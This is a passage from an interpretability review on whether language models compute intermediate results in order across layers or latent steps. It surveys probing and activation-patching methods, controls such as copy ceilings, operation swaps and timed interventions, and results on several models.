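A *looped* model passes its hidden states through the same layers several times before it produces a token. This adds depth without adding weights and makes the facts and skills in those layers available on every pass. Zhang and colleagues shared weights between the lower and upper layers of their two-hop model for a similar purpose. We might therefore expect looped models to show intermediate values in a clear order, one or more per pass.

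*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) looked for intermediate results appearing before the final answer in Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. Huginn has two opening layers, four layers that it repeats r times, and two closing layers. An input therefore goes through 2 + 4r + 2 layers, which is 68 for 16 passes. The study decoded the model's states with the logit lens and a *coda lens*, which runs a state through the closing layers before decoding it.

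The choice of lens matters more here than in an ordinary model. Only the state after the fourth repeated layer goes to the closing layers, so the states after the first three need not be in a form that either lens can read. A value could therefore seem to appear and disappear within each pass even though the model held it throughout. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* describes the Huginn study's main result as "probing inconsistencies", so that result provides no firm evidence of an order.

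*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* itself examined a different design, in which a model produces a few hidden vectors before it answers and feeds each one back in at the bottom layer. The model, which had three layers and produced six such vectors, learned to imitate the hidden state of a version that wrote its steps out. Its task was to repeat the calculation

new value = old value × next input + 1 (mod 50),

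where "mod 50" means the remainder after division by 50. With two steps, the intermediate value was readable throughout the hidden vectors, and patching confirmed that the model used it. With three steps, both intermediate values appeared. With four or more, up to 31, usually only the last one or two did, and giving the model between 1 and 20 hidden vectors instead of six didn't bring back the rest.

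The researchers attribute this to the arithmetic. Multiplying by 10 and adding 1 turns both 7 and 12 into 21 (mod 50), so after that step it no longer matters which of the two the old value was. A step loses some information in this way whenever the next input shares a factor with 50, as 29 of the 49 possible inputs do. The answer to a long problem therefore depends mostly on the last few inputs, and computing the early values helps the model little. With a modulus of 41, a prime number, no step loses information, but the model's accuracy fell sharply and even the last intermediate value was no longer readable. Extra hidden steps therefore didn't make this model follow a long chain with either modulus.

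A different small model did use its hidden steps in order. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, trained 4-layer models to read lists of statements like "A is B" and decide which of two candidates a starting point leads to. The training problems had 3 to 6 hops and the test problems 7 to 12. The models that computed six hidden vectors before answering did best on the longer problems. A model that answered directly relied heavily on a shortcut, favoring candidates with fewer statements pointing to them, which tended to be correct. Its accuracy changed a great deal when the researchers reversed that tendency.

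They then tested whether the hidden vectors follow the chain. For each problem, they made a twin by swapping the endings of two statements at a chosen depth, which made the other candidate correct. They transplanted one hidden vector from the twin into the original run and checked whether the answer changed to match the twin's. In the version that had access to only the hidden vectors when it answered, transplanting an early vector could change the answer if the swap was near the start of the chain, but only later vectors had this effect if the swap was further along.

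Step-by-step computation predicts this order, but here it appears across successive hidden vectors rather than across the layers of one forward pass. The vectors also don't correspond to single hops, since six were enough for chains of up to 12 hops and the model did about equally well with five or seven.

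## What besides step-by-step computation could produce or hide the order?

Suppose a probe finds the 12 in Tom's question at layer 14 and the 7 at layer 20. Step-by-step computation should produce that order, but other processes can produce it too, and a model that does compute step by step may show no order. Some of these cases come from biased thresholds, chance matches or calculations that the model regroups to run in parallel. In others, the probe itself computes the value from the inputs, the model never uses the value, answers appear late in every task, two routes lead to the answer, or the researcher reads the wrong token or looks for the wrong kind of encoding. Each explanation can be tested with a control, but few layer-order studies have run these controls.

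### When the probe does the arithmetic

A linear probe can't multiply two separately stored numbers in general, but it can do so for small ones. Suppose the state at one token holds copies of two digits from 1 to 9, b and c, and each digit has its own code. A probe can learn to give each candidate product v the score

score(v) = log v × (log b + log c) − (log v)² / 2.

The parts of the score that depend on b and c are added together, as a linear probe requires. The score is highest when log v = log b + log c, which means v = b × c. For 3 and 4, the highest-scoring value is 12. A probe could therefore find 12 in a state where the model had only copied the 3 and the 4, and the researcher would mistakenly place the multiplication at the layer where the copies arrived.

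Copies of the inputs do reach the last token. Merin tested this with sets of ten questions that differ in one digit. An ordinary probe mostly missed the digit at the last token, but subtracting each set's average state, which removes everything the ten versions share, made it readable.

The traces also include information the model doesn't need. Merin added an irrelevant sentence about the benches in a nearby park to the questions and varied either the number of benches or their colour. In the looped model Ouro, the same method read the number with an accuracy of 0.96 to 1.00 and the colour with an accuracy of 0.99 to 1.00. The last token therefore carries information about many earlier tokens, whether or not the answer depends on them.

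Arithmetic studies can still have this issue, even though the ordinary probe failed on these word problems. When the questions differed only in their numbers, as in most layer-order tests of arithmetic, the probe decoded both inputs at the last token with an accuracy of 0.96 to 1.00.

### Three checks on a computed value

Merin, an independent researcher, proposed a protocol for distinguishing computed values from copied ones. Merin set most of the predictions and decision rules before running each study. Three of the protocol's checks matter most for layer order.

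The *copy ceiling* is the accuracy a probe could reach from copies of the inputs alone. Researchers measure it by training the same kind of probe on a list of the inputs, with a 1 in the place of each digit that occurs and a 0 everywhere else. If a probe on the hidden state does better, the model must have combined the inputs in some way.

The check works only if copies of the digits aren't enough for a probe to get the target right every time. By the formula above, the ceiling for a plain product of two digits is 100%, so no probe can beat it. Merin therefore mostly used the remainder of a sum after division by 5. The sums 4 and 9 then count as the same value, and no set of added scores can be right for every pair of digits.

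Beating the ceiling doesn't show that the model added, because a general code for the pair makes other functions of the two digits readable too. The *operation swap* deals with this by giving each problem a twin that differs only in the operation. In one version a friend "gave her B more stickers", and in the other a friend "took B of her stickers". If S is the share of the state's remaining variance that a value explains, after removing the copies, the test calculates

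D₊ = S(a + b) − S(a − b) on the plus problems,

D₋ = S(a − b) − S(a + b) on the minus problems,

I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2.

A state that always favours differences lowers D₊ and raises D₋ by the same amount, which leaves I unchanged. To pass, both D values must be positive and I must be at least 0.30 of the share that the needed value explains. Merin set the 0.30 threshold using 420 artificial sets of states that contained copies and random mixtures but no computed value. The highest ratio among them was 0.19.

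The *clamp* tests whether the model uses the value. The researcher replaces only the part of the hidden state that encodes the value with the same part from a partner question, then checks whether the output changes to match. Copies of the inputs may overlap with that part, so the researcher first removes the directions that encode the inputs. Replacing a random part of the same size serves as the baseline.

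Merin tried these checks on cases with a known answer. Clamping the sub-answer one token before Qwen2.5-7B wrote it made the model write the partner's value in 61% of pairs, while clamping the random part never did. The operation swap passed in two families of models at the token before they wrote a result. But in small transformers trained from scratch, it also passed at tokens where the value was present but unused. Passing the operation swap is therefore evidence that a value is present, but only the clamp is evidence that the model uses it.

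Even all three checks may not settle the matter. In word problems of the form a + b − c, the unwritten sum a + b passed the operation swap in Ouro just before the model wrote the last digit of the answer. But a + b also equals the answer plus c, so a state that held only the answer and a copy of c would give the same result. Tom's question has the same ambiguity, since 12 is also 7 + 5.

Layer order can help here if the sum is clearly readable before the answer, because a model can't rebuild the 12 from a 7 it hasn't computed. In Ouro, the sum wasn't clearly readable first. After one pass through the layers, the sum and the answer were each about 0.16 above the copy ceiling, and after two passes the answer was ahead, 0.53 to 0.38. Clamping the sum changed the answer's last digit in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random part, so Merin left open whether Ouro uses the sum.

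### Are sub-answers ready before the written steps?

Merin then applied the protocol to a claim in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024). The paper tests whether models solve a problem while reading it and then write out steps for show. Its problems look like "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?", where B is the sub-answer. Kudo and colleagues trained a separate probe for every token, layer and variable on 10,000 problems, and counted a value as computed at the first token where accuracy passed 90%. No equation appeared in both the training and the test problems, so the probes couldn't memorise results.

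Before Qwen2.5-7B wrote any steps, the best probe read B correctly in 50.5% of problems and A in 17.9%. While the model was writing them, the figures rose to 100% and 97.4%. Eight other models, all from 2024, showed the same pattern. Kudo and colleagues concluded that models compute sub-answers as they write.

The 50.5% leaves room for doubt, since a value could be present but hard to read. When Merin had Qwen2.5-7B answer such problems directly, it was correct in 69% of random cases, and several of the usual signs pointed to an early sub-answer. A probe read the sub-answer at the last token of the prompt with an accuracy of 0.58, compared with 0.20 for always naming the most common value. The model had combined the inputs beyond the copy ceiling at every position tested. A clamp that left the copies in place changed the answer in 28% to 35% of pairs.

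With the copies and the answer's own code removed, the clamp changed the answer in only 1% to 3% of pairs. But the removal also took out about half or more of the sub-answer's code, which made the clamp too weak to rule the sub-answer out. Merin therefore switched to replacing whole hidden states, using pairs of problems like these:

| Problem | Sub-answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1 + b, b = 3 + 2 | 5 | 6 |
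| a = 2 + b, b = 3 + 1 | 4 | 6 |

If the model carries the sub-answer forward as a separate value, moving states from the lower problem into the upper one should give 1 + 4 = 5, which is the answer to neither problem. Merin replaced the states at all five tokens between the sub-answer's equation and the token just before the answer, after every layer at once. The model then gave the predicted answer in 0.2% to 0.3% of 1,000 pairs of each type. When the state was replaced at the one number that differed in the sub-answer's equation, the model gave the predicted answer in 88% to 90% of pairs.

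So the model doesn't carry the sub-answer past its equation as a separate value. This design can't detect whether the final answer is already being passed to the last token, because both problems have the same final answer. In pairs with different answers, replacing the five tokens produced the partner's answer in about 8% of cases, mostly because of the equals sign just before the answer. This was below the 10% threshold Merin had set in advance, but it wasn't zero, so a weak early copy of the answer remains possible.

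The result supports Kudo and colleagues on the sub-answer. It also weakens the suggestion that Qwen2.5-72B might have worked out the middle values in Yu's chains of assignments at tokens Yu didn't probe, since a smaller model of the same family didn't do this on a two-step problem. But Merin tested only single-digit problems that the model answered correctly, and a model ten times larger may work differently.

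### Values that are readable but unused

When Qwen2.5-7B names the capital of a city's country, the country is readable at the last token by layer 12, and the capital forms between layers 20 and 24. A layer-order test at that token would therefore find the country at least eight layers before the capital, even though the model doesn't use the country there.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the country a city is in. It looks up the country at the city's token, and the country also appears at the last token, in an earlier layer than the capital, but the model doesn't use it there. A test at the last token would lead to the correct conclusion that the model looks up the country first, but the evidence would not support it. A model that had memorised which capital goes with which city might have the same unused country at the last token, and the test would give the same result.

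Merin found readable but unused values in all three settings that allowed the check. Two of these values were the sub-answer at the last token of the arithmetic prompt and, in the small transformers, a computed value that probes could read at filler tokens with an accuracy of 0.63 to 1.00. High probe accuracy at a token therefore doesn't show that the model uses the value there. Replacing the state at that token can show this, but if nothing changes, the researcher also has to show that the same kind of replacement works somewhere else. Otherwise, the method may be too weak to detect an effect.

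### Easy values early, answers late

The order may also reflect the kind of word rather than any computation. Gupta and colleagues found that common words appear in earlier layers than nouns and verbs. They also traced single facts from MQuAKE, the dataset that Liu and colleagues used for longer chains. One-token answers first appeared at about layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B, while the first token of longer answers did not appear until about layer 25 in both models.

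The later tokens of a multi-token answer need fewer layers. In three-token answers from Pythia, the first token appeared at about layer 27, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. Gupta and colleagues think the first token is the hardest because it sets the direction of the whole answer.

A one-token bridge such as "Texas" could therefore appear ten layers before an answer with a longer name, even if the two came from unrelated questions. In Llama 3 8B, the gap would be about five layers, still more than the 1.4 layers between the first bridge and the answer in Liu and colleagues' four-hop questions. Gupta and colleagues didn't test multi-step questions, and their four models date from 2019 to 2024, so the size of the effect in a layer-order test is unknown.

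The final answer may also appear late simply because it is the model's output. In multiple-choice tasks, models ranked the valid options near the top in the first half of the layers and settled on one in the second half. On questions about whether a text was positive or negative, Pythia on average favoured "positive" until the last layer. If a model commits to its output only at the end, the answer 7 will appear after the intermediate result 12 even if the model didn't use the 12 to compute it.

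To separate these effects, a researcher can make the same number an intermediate value in one question and the final value in another. For example, Tom's question can be paired with this one: "Tom has 3 red pens and 4 blue pens and buys 5 more. How many does he have?" The numbers in the question are the same, but now 7 is the intermediate value and 12 is the answer. The layers below are invented to illustrate the comparison.

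| Question | Layer of 12 | Layer of 7 | Final minus intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 boxes of 4, loses 5 | 14 | 20 | 6 |
| 3 red and 4 blue, buys 5 | 18 | 16 | 2 |

If 12 is easier to read than 7, the gap widens in Tom's question and narrows by the same amount in the twin. The average gap, (6 + 2) / 2 = 4 layers, is therefore due to the roles of the numbers, and the 2-layer difference from that average in each question is due to the numbers themselves. If the average were zero, the order would reflect only which number is easier to read.

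Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues may already have the data for such a comparison, because the same value can be an intermediate result in one of their expressions and the final answer in another. For example, 9 is an intermediate result in 2 + 3 × 3 and the final answer in 1 + 2 × 4.

The comparison can't distinguish an answer that appears late because it depends on the earlier step from one that would usually appear late anyway. A one-step question with the same answer, such as "Tom has 12 pens and loses 5", would help. If the 7 appeared at layer 20 there as well, its late appearance in the two-step question would not be evidence that it depended on the multiplication.

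Researchers can also ask a model to work something out silently, so that the final value isn't the next output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an example with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers told the model to copy a sentence about an old painting while concentrating on 3² − 2. They read its hidden states with a *Jacobian lens*, which estimates how much a state at a given layer would raise the chance of each word coming up now or later, on average over many texts.

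When the model was halfway through writing "crookedly", the lens showed words about arithmetic in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the last layers the next part of "crookedly". The model wasn't about to write "seven", so a general tendency for outputs to form late can't explain why it came after "nine". But this is a single prompt, and the larger trials recorded how often the right result appeared, not the order of the results. "Nine" may also be easier to reach than "seven", because the model has surely seen 3² = 9 many times.

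The same work gives some evidence that the tuned lens can hide intermediate steps, since on prompts with an unspoken step it tended to skip ahead to the output.

### Two routes at once

A model may compute and use the intermediate value but also get the answer partly in another way. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The researchers concluded that it worked out Texas as an intermediate step but also used a shortcut in parallel.

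To trace the steps, they built a replacement for the model's MLPs out of 30 million *features*, units that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. They drew a graph of how the features influenced one another on this prompt and then tested it on the original model:

- **Suppressing Dallas.** This weakened the features for Texas and for saying "Austin", but hardly affected the features for saying a capital. The model then named other state capitals.
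- **Suppressing "capital".** This weakened the features for saying a capital or "Austin" and left those for Texas largely unchanged.
- **Replacing Texas.** When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, taken from the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

The Sacramento result is good evidence that the model can go from a state to its capital. It doesn't show how much of the original answer, "Austin", came through Texas, because a strong enough push towards California could also override a shortcut. Some other replacements, none of them US states, needed a stronger push. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from the successes.

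Swapping in a state from a real question, at its natural strength, gives a better idea of how much each route contributes. In Merin's city questions, replacing only the part of the state that encodes the country changed the answer in 79% of pairs, compared with 85% for the whole state. If a direct link from city to capital had been strong, the original city's name would have kept the answer from changing much more often. Qwen2.5-7B therefore seems to rely mostly on the country in these questions.

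Another control is to choose questions for which a shortcut is unlikely. Yang, Kassner and colleagues did this in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, with questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. They left out questions where the starting entity and the answer might have appeared together in the training data, and those where a model could guess from part of the wording. Researchers could also disable one route to the answer. Anthropic reports that when it kept Claude from using the representations that the Jacobian lens detects, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts but lost more complex abilities. A model treated this way might therefore still give memorised answers but fail on questions that it normally answers in two steps.

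A model can also compute parts of a single result in parallel. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) presents evidence that Llama 3 8B computes the units, tens and hundreds digits of a result with separate groups of MLP neurons, mostly in layers 15 to 24. The test was to replace one group's activity and check whether only the matching digit changed. If the digits form separately, the order in which they become readable doesn't show that one depends on another.

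Mistakes can help show how a model reached its answer. If the model subtracts from its own intermediate value, a mistake in the multiplication should carry through to the answer. For example, a model that is given 3 × 4 − 5 and takes 3 × 4 to be 14 should answer 9. If the intermediate value is right and the answer is wrong, or the reverse, either the subtraction failed or the model reached the answer another way.

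Comparing how well a probe reads the intermediate value in right and wrong answers is less reliable. In Merin's retest, a probe read this value slightly better when the model failed (0.77) than when it succeeded (0.73), which could suggest that the value didn't help the model. But two-thirds of the failures were problems with two subtractions, where the value was easiest to read. Within each pair of operations, the probe scored 0.04 lower on the failures, although the uncertainty range included zero. Researchers should therefore compare right and wrong answers on the same type of problem.

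### An order that the test misses

Conversely, a model may compute in steps that the readings don't show. This can happen when researchers read only a single token or use a probe designed for the wrong kind of code. Sun and colleagues' straight-scale probe missed a digit that other probes could read. They also plotted the states of Gemma 2 2B by the first digit of the sum. The digits showed no clear separation at layer 15, but by layer 25 they formed distinct groups around a circle. A probe built for the later arrangement could miss a value that the model held in another form ten layers earlier.

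Numbers are also harder than words to read from a model's internal states. When Merin replaced a digit in a question with a random word, an ordinary probe at the last token of Qwen2.5-1.5B identified the word with an accuracy of 0.24 to 0.74, but the digit with only 0.12 to 0.14. Changing one digit to another alters the later states far less than changing one word to another. Failing to find a number is therefore weaker evidence that it is absent than failing to find a name, which matters when comparing arithmetic with chains of facts.

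The 90% threshold that Kudo and colleagues apply to probe accuracy can miss a number that is present. On their problems with written steps, Merin's version of their probe read the two numbers in the sub-answer's equation at the last token of the prompt with accuracies of 0.59 and 0.998. The threshold would count only the second number as present at that token, but tests on sets of questions that differed in one digit showed that the first was fully present too.

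A *timed intervention* avoids most of these problems, because it doesn't require reading the value at all. To find when the model uses the 12, a researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Run Tom's question, and run a partner question with 2 boxes of 4 pens instead of 3. Its intermediate value is 8 and its answer is 3.
2. After layer 1, replace the state at the token that may hold the 12 with the state from the partner question, and let the model finish.
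3. Record whether the answer changes from 7 to 3.
4. Repeat this for every layer and for many pairs of questions, and find the last layer at which the answer still follows the swap.

The last layer at which swapping a token's state changes the answer is more informative than the first. A whole state from an early layer may carry only the number of boxes or pens, and the model can compute the 8 from there. Once the subtraction has used the 12, changing the state at that token no longer affects the answer. At the last token, swapping states begins to change the answer to 3 when the model has formed its 7 there. If the model works in steps, swaps at the token that holds the 12 should stop affecting the answer at about the layer where swaps at the last token start to.

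Merin's city questions come close to this procedure. The table shows the share of prompts in which the answer changed to the capital of the country in the other question.

| Swap after layer | State at the city's token | State at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 12 | 0.82–0.84 | at most 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.72 | at most 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.58 | at most 0.05 |
| 24 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The answer depends on the city's token until some point after layer 20, and by layer 24 it depends entirely on the last token. Two further swaps suggest that the model uses information about the country, not just the city, from the city's token. Replacing that token's state with the state of another city in the same country left the answer unchanged in 99% of cases, and replacing it with the state of a country's name changed the answer to that country's capital in 96% to 100%.

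Arithmetic looked different in the same model. In problems with a sub-answer, swapping the state at the first number of the sub-answer's equation changed the answer as predicted in 70% of pairs after layer 22, but in only 2% after layer 23. For the second number, the figures were 40% and 1%. In pairs with different answers, the token before the answer held the partner's answer in 13% or 45% of cases after layer 22 and in 76% or 95% after layer 23, depending on which number differed.

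These figures limit when the model can have computed the sub-answer. The state at the first number can't contain the sub-answer, because the model hasn't read the second number at that point. If the model had combined the two numbers at an earlier layer and used only the result, it would no longer have needed the first number's token. Since it usually still needed that token after layer 22, it probably combined the numbers just before the answer appeared. A layer-order test would have little to measure with the steps so close together. Merin notes that the model might instead look up the answer from all three numbers at once, leaving no sub-answer to find.

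A timed intervention can miss a value that the model uses, because later layers may restore the value that was replaced. In Ouro, replacing the answer's code after the third pass through the layers changed the written digit in 90% of pairs, but replacing it after the first pass did so in only 0.9%, because later passes rebuilt it. The model may also hold copies at several tokens, so changing one isn't enough. Merin therefore replaced five tokens after every layer in the retest. A whole state also carries the inputs along with the result, so a successful swap can't by itself show that the state contained the 12 and not just the 3 and the 4.

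To find the layer at which the model has multiplied, the researcher should use a partner question with the same product, such as 2 boxes of 6, and swap in its state at the number of pens. If that state holds only a 6, the model combines it with the original 3 and answers 3 × 6 − 5 = 13. If it already holds the product, the answer stays at 7. The model has therefore done the multiplication at the layer where the answer changes from 13 to 7.

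### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make the most similar predictions about the order of the readings, which is all that many studies measure. The table also shows what each one predicts for questions the model gets wrong, questions with an extra dependent step, and swaps of the intermediate value.

| Explanation | Order of the readings | Wrong answers | Added steps | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
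| Step-by-step computation | Intermediate value first, or both in the same layer | A wrong intermediate value leads to the matching wrong answer | The answer appears in later layers, until the model runs out of depth | The answer follows the new value until the model has used the old one |
| The probe works out the value from the inputs | Intermediate value appears when the inputs reach the token, together with combinations the question doesn't need | The probe finds the correct value even if the model fails | More values become readable, but the answer need not appear later | Swapping the inputs changes the answer, but swapping the value's own code doesn't |
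| The value is present but unused | Either order | The value's errors and the answer's errors are unrelated | The answer need not appear later | No effect at that token |
| Easy values appear early and answers late | Easier value first, answer near the end in every task | Wrong answers appear as late as right ones | The answer stays at about the same layer | No prediction, because the model may or may not use the value |
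| Two routes lead to the answer | Either order | The intermediate value can be right and the answer wrong, or the reverse | A shortcut may give the answer at the same layer as before | The answer follows in only some questions, or only after a strong push |
| The test misses the order | Intermediate value late or absent where the researcher looked | Errors carry through, but the readings don't show it | The answer appears later, while some of the steps remain unreadable | The answer follows at the token that holds the value, even if no probe could read it there |
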